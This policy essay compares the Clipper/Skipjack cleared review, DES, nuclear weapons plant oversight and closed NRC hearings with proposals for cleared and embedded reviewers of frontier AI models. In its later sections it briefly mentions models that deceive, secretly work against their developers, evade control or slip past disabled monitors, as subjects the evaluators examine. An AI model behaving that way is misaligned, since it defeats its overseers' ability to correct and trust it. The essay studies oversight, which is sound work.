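In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The chip used Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and classified as Secret and not releasable to foreigners. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, an arrangement called key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip would send an access field containing an encrypted copy of that call's key. Police who intercepted the call could ask the agencies for the two halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key from the field, and decrypt the conversation.

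Critics suspected that the NSA had also built a hidden way into the Skipjack cipher. To answer them, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited 11 outside experts to examine it. *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993) reports that the experts had to obtain clearances and agree to speak publicly about their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six of the 11 declined the invitation.

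The five who accepted were well qualified, but several had ties to the government or the product. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government nuclear weapons laboratory. Stephen Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers. David Maher was helping AT&T build a telephone device around the chip, and Walter Tuchman had worked on the previous national cipher at IBM. The fifth, Dorothy Denning, was a computer scientist at Georgetown University.

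The outside reviewers of the SKIPJACK cipher had generous access but little time. They first met on June 21 and published an interim report on July 28. According to *SKIPJACK Review* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), the cipher's designer explained it to the reviewers in full, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described the attempts to break it. Denning ran tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from the agency's staff. A full evaluation would have taken "many man-years", so the group mostly reviewed the NSA's own work and added some tests.

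The reviewers reached three conclusions. The first was that if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years before trying every possible Skipjack key was as cheap as trying every key of DES, the existing national standard, was in 1993. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long and DES's were 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so Skipjack had 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many. The cost of computing would therefore have to halve 24 times, which would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years.

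They also saw no significant risk of a shortcut that would avoid trying all the keys. They had looked for patterns in the output, unusually weak keys and weaknesses to differential cryptanalysis, a method that compares how small changes in a message alter the encrypted text. Finally, they concluded that the cipher would stay strong even if an attacker knew how it worked. Keeping it secret instead hid the NSA's design techniques and stopped people from building compatible devices without the police access.

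The reviewers recognized that a caller's security depended on the whole system, including the chips and stored keys as well as the cipher. They left the whole system for a final report because parts of it were still being designed. Three years later, the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) still cited only the interim report when it described their work.

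Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined another part of the system without clearance to see the classified design. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that NSA staff gave him sample encryption cards containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish what he found. The cipher remained sealed inside the chip, but he could send data to the card and see what it accepted.

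Blaze asked whether someone could use the strong cipher while disabling the police access. The receiving chip was supposed to prevent this by decrypting a call only after checking its access field. He found that the check was too weak, because with enough automated guesses a user could produce a field that passed it but was useless to the police.

He sent his paper to his NSA contacts in April 1994, and someone later passed a copy to a reporter. The New York Times (1994) reported that the flaw would let two people hold a coded conversation that law enforcement couldn't unscramble, but would not let a third party break other people's coded conversations.

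The reviewers could therefore be right about Skipjack, the cipher meant to keep strangers out, even though the system failed at its other job of letting the police in. That job depended on the access field, and testing the cipher could not have shown whether the field worked. The flaw also undermined one of the reasons for secrecy, because Blaze had found a way around the police access without learning how Skipjack worked.

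The government did not regard this as a serious failure. In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, NIST quoted Blaze's estimate that the method could take 28 minutes, far too long for setting up a phone call. NIST added that government researchers had known the access feature could be defeated and had accepted the weakness because exploiting it took so much trouble. That is a reasonable engineering compromise, but the reviewers' public report does not mention it. If officials had disclosed the weakness, buyers and Congress could have considered it before an outsider found it.

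The review did not win over the main critics. Even before the report came out, Jim Bidzos complained that the reviewers would examine only part of the system. He had a commercial interest in the dispute because his company sold a competing encryption product, but Blaze's work later supported his point.

The way NIST had set up the review gave critics another reason for doubt. *NIST Explains Clipper "Review"* (Sobel, 1993) published the agency's answer to a records request from Sobel's group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. NIST explained that it had convened the experts so that they could satisfy themselves about the cipher and encourage its "widespread acceptance" in the marketplace. It argued that the law opening advisory panels to public scrutiny did not apply because the experts were not there to advise the government. NIST also had none of the records used in the evaluation,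 and any such records were at the NSA.

The National Research Council described the investigation as "limited by time and resources" and pointed out that a secret cipher leaves users dependent on experts who can't fully disclose what they know. Clipper eventually disappeared, but not necessarily because people rejected the reviewers' findings. Blaze thinks it would have failed anyway, because software was making encryption cheap while Clipper required special hardware, and because a growing store of keys would have been an attractive target.

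### What researchers found once Skipjack was public

The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998. Academics had written up their first observations by the next day, after several hours of analysis, according to *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998).

Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 steps, called rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) showed how to attack a version with one round missing. The attack relies on changes in the data that the cipher could never produce. If a guessed key implies such a change, the guess must be wrong. Eliminating keys this way takes about 2^78 steps, a quarter of the 2^80 needed to try every key.

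That attack was far too slow to threaten anyone's phone calls and did not work on the full cipher, so the 1993 reviewers' conclusion held up. But the academics showed that the cipher had a very small margin of safety against this kind of attack, which the reviewers' summary had not conveyed. The academics also removed three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations, a basic way of combining bits, and broke the altered version in seconds on a personal computer.

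Blaming the five reviewers for missing an attack that other researchers developed years later would be unfair. The cleared group had five weeks, while publication let many people try new methods for as long as they liked. Later advances in the field couldn't strengthen the group's report unless someone with access repeated the work.

### DES, where the secret choices helped

Skipjack's critics had good reason to be suspicious, because they remembered the arguments over DES. IBM developed that cipher around 1974 with NSA involvement, and the government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. Its design was public, but IBM and the NSA kept some of the reasons for it secret.

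The suspicion centered on the tables that DES used to scramble data and on the length of its key. According to an encyclopedia article reproduced by SolarSPELL, the NSA helped strengthen the tables but wanted a 48-bit key, while IBM wanted 64 bits, and they settled on 56. The article also quotes an account that the NSA gave Tuchman a clearance so he could work with the agency on the design. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* names him as one of IBM's main contributors. He therefore knew the technology well when he reviewed Skipjack, but critics of the earlier collaboration would hardly have considered him independent.

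In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, the method that the Skipjack reviewers later used. It worked surprisingly badly against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, then explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team had built in safeguards against this method from the beginning. An attacker using it would need more than 10^15 bytes of specially chosen text.

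So the secret changes to the tables had strengthened the cipher. Its weakness was the short key, which critics had been able to see all along. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a DES key in less than three days by trying possible keys.

DES shows that secrecy doesn't necessarily hide bad work, but users had to wait 13 years for public evidence that the tables were sound. When NIST needed a replacement, it held an open competition. Route Fifty's *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (2001) reports that the agency received more than 1,400 pages of comment and analysis, many of them from leading experts. The industry had mistrusted the handling of DES, but it took part enthusiastically. Anyone could try to break the candidates, so NIST did not have to ask the public to trust five people.

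### The nuclear weapons plants

The nuclear weapons plants had a longer history of secrecy and did much more damage. From the 1940s, the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors made the weapons material, set most of the safety rules and checked their own contractors. They classified the designs, production figures and many operating records. Those who could see them generally worked for the agencies or their contractors, so nearby residents had no independent expert to consult.

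At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, workers used mercury to process lithium for hydrogen bombs. In 1983, after a local newspaper filed a records request, the Department of Energy released a 1977 report showing that about 2.4 million pounds of mercury had been lost or was unaccounted for. There was a security argument for withholding the mercury figures, because someone could use them to help estimate how much lithium the plant had produced. But people could also have learned from them that mercury might be in the local creek.

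In 1986, the department made public about 19,000 pages of records on the Hanford plant in Washington State. They showed that the plant had released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s and 1950s, including a deliberate release in December 1949. Residents learned this more than 35 years later, too late to avoid drinking contaminated milk.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, and it began work the following year. The board is a federal agency independent of the Department of Energy, which runs the plants. The president appoints up to five members, with Senate approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The members and technical staff hold the clearances they need to examine classified facilities and documents.

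The board can hold hearings, demand documents and station inspectors at the plants, but it can't fine anyone or close a building. Its main power is to send the Secretary of Energy a formal recommendation, which the Secretary must publicly accept or reject. If the Secretary rejects it and the board insists, Congress learns of the disagreement. When the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health, it must also inform the president.

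The law requires the board to publish its recommendations unless they contain classified or otherwise protected information. The board also posts its inspectors' regular reports on its website. These reports can describe a faulty ventilation system or a missed safety check without revealing how to build a warhead. The department may comment on draft recommendations, which lets officials correct errors but also argue for softer wording.

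In one of its most useful findings, the board warned in 2009 that an earthquake followed by a fire at the plutonium facility in Los Alamos, New Mexico, could expose people outside the site to a radiation dose more than 100 times the department's safety guideline. The department accepted the board's recommendation and began improvements. An uncleared engineer could have studied the earthquake risk but would have struggled to learn how much plutonium might burn.

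The board has not prevented every accident. In 2014, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository near Carlsbad, New Mexico, because workers had packed it with an unsuitable absorbent. The board oversaw both sites. The release contaminated part of the repository and exposed workers to small amounts of radiation. The board also has no legal authority to judge the safety of the weapons themselves.

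In May 2018, the Department of Energy issued Order 140.1, which narrowed the role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The order excluded from the board's oversight some facilities that the department thought posed no danger beyond the site boundary. It also let officials withhold documents recording advice given before a decision. The department argued that it was clarifying responsibilities, while the board objected that the order conflicted with its legal powers.

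The inspectors already had clearances, so the disagreement was mainly about which parts of the board's work officials would accept as grounds for access. At public hearings, the board questioned department officials and heard from people who lived near the plants. Local watchdog groups that often criticized the department defended the board, which suggests that its reports had earned some trust outside government.

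Congress settled much of the argument in December 2019 by requiring that the board get "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information it considers necessary. The Secretary could still refuse access to anyone who lacked the right clearance or did not need the information for their duties. The department revised its order in 2020 and signed an agreement with the board on working together in 2022.

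The board can't fully use these rights when too many of its seats are empty. It needs three members for a quorum, and departures left it with fewer in 2025. Without a quorum, inspectors can keep visiting plants, but the board ordinarily can't issue the formal recommendations that the Secretary must answer. Whether it is a working model in 2026 therefore depends on its current membership as well as its statute.

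### Closed hearings on civilian nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian nuclear plants, and members of the public can request a hearing to challenge a license. Some of the evidence is classified. Much of the rest is Safeguards Information, an unclassified category that covers guards, alarms, weaknesses in a plant's defenses and similar details. To see it, people must pass a background check and have a need to know.

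San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a citizens' group, has opposed the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California since the 1970s. In an early dispute over the plant's security plan, a commission appeal board ruled that the group could see relevant parts of the plan if it had a qualified expert and accepted a protective order. The board later held a closed hearing, where the group's representatives could question the plan under nondisclosure rules. In 1981, the board found that the plan met the commission's requirements.

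The public couldn't read the details, but a critic could test them in front of people with authority to decide. In the Skipjack review, by contrast, the agency promoting the product had invited the experts. Access was still narrow, because the group had to show that its expert could evaluate the documents at issue, and nobody could use the hearing to search the plant's files for other problems.

A second dispute began in 2002, when the plant's owner wanted to store used fuel in steel and concrete casks. Mothers for Peace asked the commission to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. The commission refused, partly because it thought a public environmental review was the wrong place for sensitive security questions.

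In 2006, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the group. The judges accepted that the commission might have to keep some information secret, but said this did not justify skipping the analysis. The ruling did not settle the question nationally, because another appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about terrorism reviews in 2009.

The commission then did the study and concluded that an attack would have no significant environmental effect. It published that conclusion but withheld the attack scenarios and other details behind it. The group argued that the commission had ignored a more serious scenario in which attackers pierced a cask and set the metal around the fuel on fire. It asked for a closed hearing so its representatives could examine the protected evidence.

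The commission refused to hold a closed hearing, and the same appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011, finding that the laws Mothers for Peace relied on did not require one. The group had therefore won the right to an analysis but could not test its secret assumptions. The commission may have had a good answer to the fire scenario, but outsiders had no way to check it.

### Why some of these reviews earned more trust

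People had more reason to believe the Safety Board than to believe the Skipjack reviewers. The Board could choose what to inspect and return to check whether the department had fixed a problem. Its recommendations put specific criticisms on the public record, and the Secretary had to answer them. The Skipjack reviewers could publish frankly, and nothing in their report suggests that the NSA hid the cipher from them, but their role ended with their short assignment.

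A clearance alone did not provide any of this. The safety inspectors had clearances in 2018 and still had to fight over documents. Mothers for Peace offered to work under secrecy rules, but in the later case it had no right to a hearing where it could use the information. The law gave the Safety Board a basis for resisting the department, and Congress was willing to strengthen that law when the dispute became public.

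The Skipjack group deliberately limited its conclusions to the cipher, but buyers needed to know whether the whole system worked. An AI reviewer who examined only a model's refusal training could likewise write an accurate but incomplete report if a customer's version ran with different filters. A Safety Board inspector, by contrast, can examine a building, its procedures and the people operating it together.

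Uncleared outsiders added something the official reviewers had not. Blaze needed a working device and permission to publish, not the secret design. After declassification, academics could check the cleared group's conclusion instead of relying on the group's reputation.

The comparison with AI is limited because Skipjack was a fixed mathematical procedure that could be described completely in a short document. A frontier model has far too many learned numbers for a reviewer to understand its behavior by reading them, and the developer may change the model or its filters a few weeks after the review. The 1993 group could estimate how long its first conclusion would hold, but a reviewer of an AI model might have to start again after the next update.

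Secrecy also matters more for AI tests than for cipher evaluations, because an AI test loses its value once developers can train on the questions. A good cipher should remain safe even if its design is public, so publishing Skipjack did not make the NSA's earlier evaluation useless. Open competition worked well for choosing a cipher, but it can't replace every secret test of a model.

The nuclear comparison is weaker in other ways. The government owns most of the weapons plants, so Congress can more easily send inspectors into them. Frontier developers are private companies, and the federal review of their models is voluntary. Secrets also change more slowly at a plutonium facility than at an AI company, so an inspector can spend years learning how one building works.

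People living near a weapons plant also had evidence that no agency could completely classify. They could test a well or measure mercury in a creek, even if they couldn't find out what had happened inside the plant. But when a model makes an error on a classified network, the only evidence may be that network's logs.

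## Could cleared reviewers check frontier models?

A cleared reviewer is a person or body outside the developer that holds the clearances needed to examine secret details and report on them. The Skipjack experts and the nuclear safety board fit that description, but only the board could choose what to inspect and return later. Several bodies already do part of this job for AI models, and others have offered to. There is no known published review of a model on a classified network.

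### Five tests

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop for a friendly auditor. A reviewer of secret work faces a second party with something to protect, the agency that buys the model. Five tests take account of both:

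- **Access.** The reviewer can examine the version in use, switch off its filters and read the raw test records.
- **Independence.** Neither the developer nor the buying agency pays the reviewer or gives it orders.
- **Publication.** The reviewer can publish an unclassified conclusion, even an unwelcome one, and tell readers that something is missing.
- **Protection from removal.** Neither the developer nor the agency can end the review or take away a clearance because it dislikes the findings.
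- **Remit.** The reviewer covers loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions and evades efforts to stop it, as well as weapons and cyber risks.

Reviews can easily leave out loss of control, because government testers concentrate on subjects where they hold secret knowledge. Checking for it requires less knowledge of weapons and more knowledge of how the developer trained and monitored the model. Apollo Research (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control, including for models that governments buy for high-stakes uses. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

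### The nuclear tests of Claude

Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to have a model evaluated in a Top Secret environment. Axios reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) first tested Claude 3 Sonnet, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside testers particularly helpful in classified fields such as nuclear security, where a developer may lack the data and expertise to test its own model.

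After a year of testing, NNSA staff gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company's team. Anthropic turned it into the classifier mentioned earlier and sent its test results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the right labels.

Anthropic published preliminary results in which the classifier caught 94.8 percent of weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labeled 96.2 percent of all test cases correctly. About 73 percent of the test cases must have been weapons queries, since missing 5.2 percent of them produced the entire 3.8 percent error rate. Such queries are rare in real traffic, so a low false-alarm rate matters much more there. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news. A second tool, which summarizes flagged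 conversations together, identified them as harmless.

The public can therefore judge something about the filter but almost nothing about what the model knows. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company runs no nuclear evaluations of its own and doesn't publish the NNSA's results. The NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so an auditor with all of Anthropic's files would still lack the underlying evidence.

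The NNSA's experts are well qualified to judge whether an answer would help a bomb maker. They don't work for Anthropic, and the NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon. The department isn't wholly independent, since scientists at its laboratories have also tried Claude on their own research problems. The larger weaknesses are that the testers publish no results and cover only nuclear and radiological risks.

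The arrangement also depends on continued goodwill. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Testing a model for dangers is different from using it for office work, but a dispute like that could easily end a voluntary partnership.

### CAISI's testing with other agencies

CAISI, now CAISSI, works with more companies and on more subjects. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, along with renegotiated versions of earlier ones. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none.

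The agreements support testing in classified environments. Specialists from elsewhere in government can take part in CAISI's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. A weapons scientist could bring secret knowledge to a test that Commerce Department staff couldn't have designed alone.

This gives CAISI good access, at least for judging dangerous abilities, but makes its independence less clear. When the Commerce Department set up the task force in November 2024, the members included the NSA and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which later awarded the 2025 frontier AI contracts. That office's staff may know better than anyone how the military will use a model, but they also have a reason to want the models they bought to look sound.

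CAISI is outside the Pentagon. It is also industry's main point of contact with the government, which could make it reluctant to embarrass the companies that volunteer their models. No known rule protects the center's findings or leaders from political pressure, such as the director's quick firing and the informal reporting to the White House that the Associated Press described.

Unlike the NNSA, CAISI used to publish some of its work, but it stopped in 2026. It is also unclear whether CAISI's remit covers loss of control. OpenAI described CAISI's evaluations of its models in 2025 as covering cyber, chemical, biological and other national security subjects, and CAISI later tested how attackers could hijack ChatGPT Agent. Hijacking is a different problem from loss of control, in which an agent pursues a goal nobody gave it.

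### What the British institute can do

UK AISI comes closest to showing that a government body can handle secrets and still publish. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not an intelligence agency, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported in October 2025 that GCHQ's former AI chief, Adam Beaumont, had become the institute's interim director.

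The institute hires people from universities, AI companies and government. In its job advertisements, it has strongly preferred candidates who can pass a counterterrorism check, and some posts need a higher clearance. It can therefore have a security specialist and a machine learning researcher work on the same test without giving all its staff access to everything.

It has the broadest remit of any government tester considered here. The sabotage tests of coding assistants and the simulated supply chain attacks described earlier are both relevant to loss of control. It publishes unfavorable results and admits its own mistakes, though it has named only some of the models it has tested.

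The institute isn't fully independent of its own government's interests either. Its parent department has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that promote the use of their models in public services. Developers also don't have to give the institute access, as the release of Mythos 5.1 showed.

The institute can't help much with classified American deployments, because its staff can see only what US officials release to the United Kingdom. It may find a fault in the commercial version of a model that the Pentagon also uses, but it can't check whether the fault remains after the Pentagon's changes.

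### OpenAI's cleared staff

Nationality is not an obstacle for a developer's employees who are US citizens. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the Department of War in February 2026, it promised that cleared engineers would work with the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop."

These employees could have the best access. They know how the company built the model and may be able to see how it behaves on secret material. If a filter fails, they might repair it that day, while an outside reviewer would have to report the problem to someone else. Alignment researchers study whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, so they are also suited to look for loss of control.

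But they are not outsiders, because OpenAI pays them and profits from the contract they would be reviewing. The public can't check what powers they have, because the Pentagon blacked out the contract's section on system oversight.

Cleared employees also risk their jobs if they say too much. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three had been closely involved with the METR inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but a cleared employee with doubts about a military deployment would notice the firings. That employee would need approval from both the company and the Pentagon before telling the public anything.

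### Would research centers be independent?

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a plan by Mingyan Liu to bring more outsiders into the secret federal review. The plan would assign the testing to federally funded research and development centers, which already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Universities or nonprofits run these centers, but the government pays for most of their work under long-term agreements.

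Liu names four candidates: the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a security engineering center run by MITRE, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The process would run as follows:

1. The agencies named in Executive Order 14409 write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to one of the centers.
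3. The center tests the model on isolated computers and keeps complete logs.
4. The center sends its sponsor a classified report, which finds that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined.
5. The NSA Director decides whether it is a covered frontier model.

Liu supports the change because the NSA both helps write the benchmark and decides which models meet it. An error could needlessly delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one pass. A separate tester might catch such errors, and officials would find it harder to ignore a written result than a colleague's opinion. She compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors do the technical work and officials make the decision.

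She argues that the centers would be independent because developers can't pay them. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so none could hope to win business from OpenAI by giving its model a good score. That is an advantage over private evaluators, some of which rely on developers for access, contracts or free computing.

These research centers are not independent of the Pentagon. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so the NSA Director would be relying on a check by the agency's own research center. The Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering sponsors the Software Engineering Institute and Lincoln Laboratory, so that official's office would be paying for opinions about products the department buys.

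A center could still give honest technical advice. Federal purchasing rules require these centers to act with objectivity and independence, and their researchers have reputations to protect. The same rules require them to disclose their affairs fully to the sponsor, which reviews the relationship before renewing it, usually at least every five years. A researcher could report a bad result without being fired immediately, but the center's managers would know that the sponsor decides whether to renew the agreement.

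The public also might not learn the results, because the report goes to the sponsor and stays classified, and the proposal doesn't require an unclassified version. The tests would mainly measure a model's cyber skills and its resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards, so a center could do them well without ever checking whether the model conceals its behavior.

In the memo, which the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reprints in full, Liu concedes that the centers are "not perfectly insulated". She still prefers them to CAISI, which she thinks has too few staff to finish enough tests in 30 days. She also thinks the security agencies are unlikely to hand any responsibility to a public-facing organization. Her plan is probably easier to adopt for that reason, but it provides little outside scrutiny.

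A separate proposal would put a new laboratory under the Commerce Department. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that the laboratory could recruit from the same pool as industry and would evaluate models, find security risks and develop measurement methods. It would be further from the Pentagon but would depend on the department that promotes American AI exports and ordered the suspension of Fable 5. Congress could reduce that problem by giving the laboratory its own duty to publish and a director whom the Commerce Secretary couldn't easily dismiss.

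### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the companies with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as of October 5, the companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

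Anthropic gave METR better terms later that month. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with them.

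METR had already shown that it would publish an unwelcome finding. In May, METR (2026) used non-public material to review the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's website lists reviews from October and November of two further parts of Anthropic's August report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

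Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for its work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines.

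OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. Their terms differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to look for models that secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports, but it can't use what employees told it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
- METR will examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results.
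- Transluce has six weeks to study OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve individual team members in many cases and decide which staff some assessors may interview. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property. thezvi adds that no assessor is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still thinks the assessors' work is worth having, as do some of the critics he quotes.

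The main strength of these arrangements is that METR and Apollo will, between them, look directly for models that deceive people or get around controls. They will use training records that few government testers are known to have seen.

### Will they see classified work?

Cleared reviewers probably could not check frontier models, because the published terms don't provide for clearances or for access to models on government networks. Anthropic's ban on customer data would presumably cover prompts and answers from a Pentagon deployment, if the company had copies at all. OpenAI's right to withhold information that poses a security risk would have the same effect.

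The companies couldn't grant this access by themselves, because an agency would have to sponsor each METR employee for a clearance and agree that the assessment gave them a need to know.

Embedded evaluators can still learn something about the military versions from the commercial model, because they may share most of their training. If evaluators find that the commercial model tends to deceive, the military versions could well have the same tendency. But the evaluators could not tell whether further training on secret material had made it worse, or whether the military's settings had disabled the monitor meant to catch it.

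### What a cleared reviewer signs

If an agency did clear a METR employee, she would first sign Standard Form 312, the government's nondisclosure agreement for classified information. Her duty to keep that information secret would last for life unless the government released her in writing, so it would continue after she left METR and after the company retired the model. If she were unsure whether a detail was classified, she would have to ask an authorized official before disclosing it.

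Reviewers who see intelligence sources or methods sign a further agreement to submit any writing that contains or describes such information for government review before showing it to anyone not authorized to see it. The agency has up to 30 working days (six weeks) to respond, which is a long wait if a developer is about to release the next version.

The Supreme Court upheld this kind of obligation in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing about the agency to it before publication, but he published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government did not claim the book revealed classified information, but the Court let the government take his profits and left in place an order that he submit future writing about the agency.

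METR would lose little money, because a safety report earns no royalties. The court order would matter more, because it could make a reviewer submit work that contained no secrets. Five former officials later challenged the review system as too vague and slow, but a federal appeals court rejected their case in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it the next year.

The duty could also affect a reviewer's ordinary work, since METR staff regularly write about commercial models. Someone who had seen a classified transcript might hesitate to describe a similar fault in a public model, even if she had discovered it independently. METR might have to write its public reports without its cleared employees, who would be some of its best-informed people.

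### Who can take a clearance away?

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court gave the executive branch wide control over security clearances. The Navy had denied a clearance to Thomas Egan, a worker at a submarine base, because of past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Court held that the board hearing his employment appeal could not second-guess the Navy's security judgment. It added that courts are reluctant to interfere in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which leaves Congress room to protect a class of reviewers by statute.

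Contractors' employees usually receive written reasons and can ask for a hearing before they permanently lose a clearance. But officials can suspend access in the meantime, and a model review might be over before the hearing. An agency that only wants to end a review may not need to revoke the clearance, because it can decide that the reviewer no longer has a need to know.

Since 2025, the Trump administration has used revocations far more openly against its critics and political opponents:

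- In January 2025, Trump revoked the clearances of dozens of former intelligence officials who had signed a 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop.
- That spring, he ordered officials to suspend clearances at several law firms that had employed or represented his opponents.
- In March, he revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for government whistleblowers, along with those of several Democratic politicians and former officials.
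- In April, he revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election, and ordered the suspension of clearances at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked.
- In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials.

The administration said that people on these lists had misused intelligence, leaked information or otherwise abused the public's trust. Many of those affected called the decisions retaliation. The SentinelOne order is the most worrying for an AI evaluator, because officials acted against a whole company's staff over something one executive said in a previous job.

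In May and June 2025, four trial judges in Washington struck down the orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, including the parts on clearances, because the orders punished the firms for protected speech and advocacy. In December 2025, another trial judge there ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance. He found that officials had revoked it without any individual security assessment, but left them free to revoke it later through the normal process for independent reasons. The government appealed these rulings.

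Courts offer more protection against a blanket order than against a decision about one person. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear an FBI agent's constitutional claims of discrimination over the loss of his clearance, because judging them would have meant reviewing the agency's security decision. If an evaluator published a critical report and the agency then opened an individual case and revoked her clearance, citing, for instance, her foreign contacts, she might well lose in court.

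### How many models could they review?

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates most applicants for security clearances. In 2025, even the fastest 90 percent of its Top Secret cases took roughly eight months on average, against a long-standing goal of 114 days. An agency can grant an interim clearance sooner, but access to nuclear weapons data normally requires the Department of Energy's own clearance. OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months, so someone who applied when the first came out would probably not have been cleared in time to check either model before its release.

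CAISI would be a natural place to employ cleared reviewers, but its budget is only $10 million a year, compared with roughly $80 million for UK AISI. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that its research-center plan would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year, at least three times CAISI's annual budget.

After that, the centers would cost $20 million to $50 million a year and start with 15 to 30 evaluations, or roughly $700,000 to $3.3 million per evaluation. Even the lower figure exceeds Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a limited private audit, though such an audit would not need a classified computer network. The federation acknowledges that its figures are tentative and that the Pentagon would have to produce a formal estimate.

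Staffing looks more manageable. The plan needs 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress allows the Pentagon's research centers each year. If five developers took part, each could have three to six evaluations annually. That would cover major releases but not every update, military version, or filter change.

### The arrangements compared

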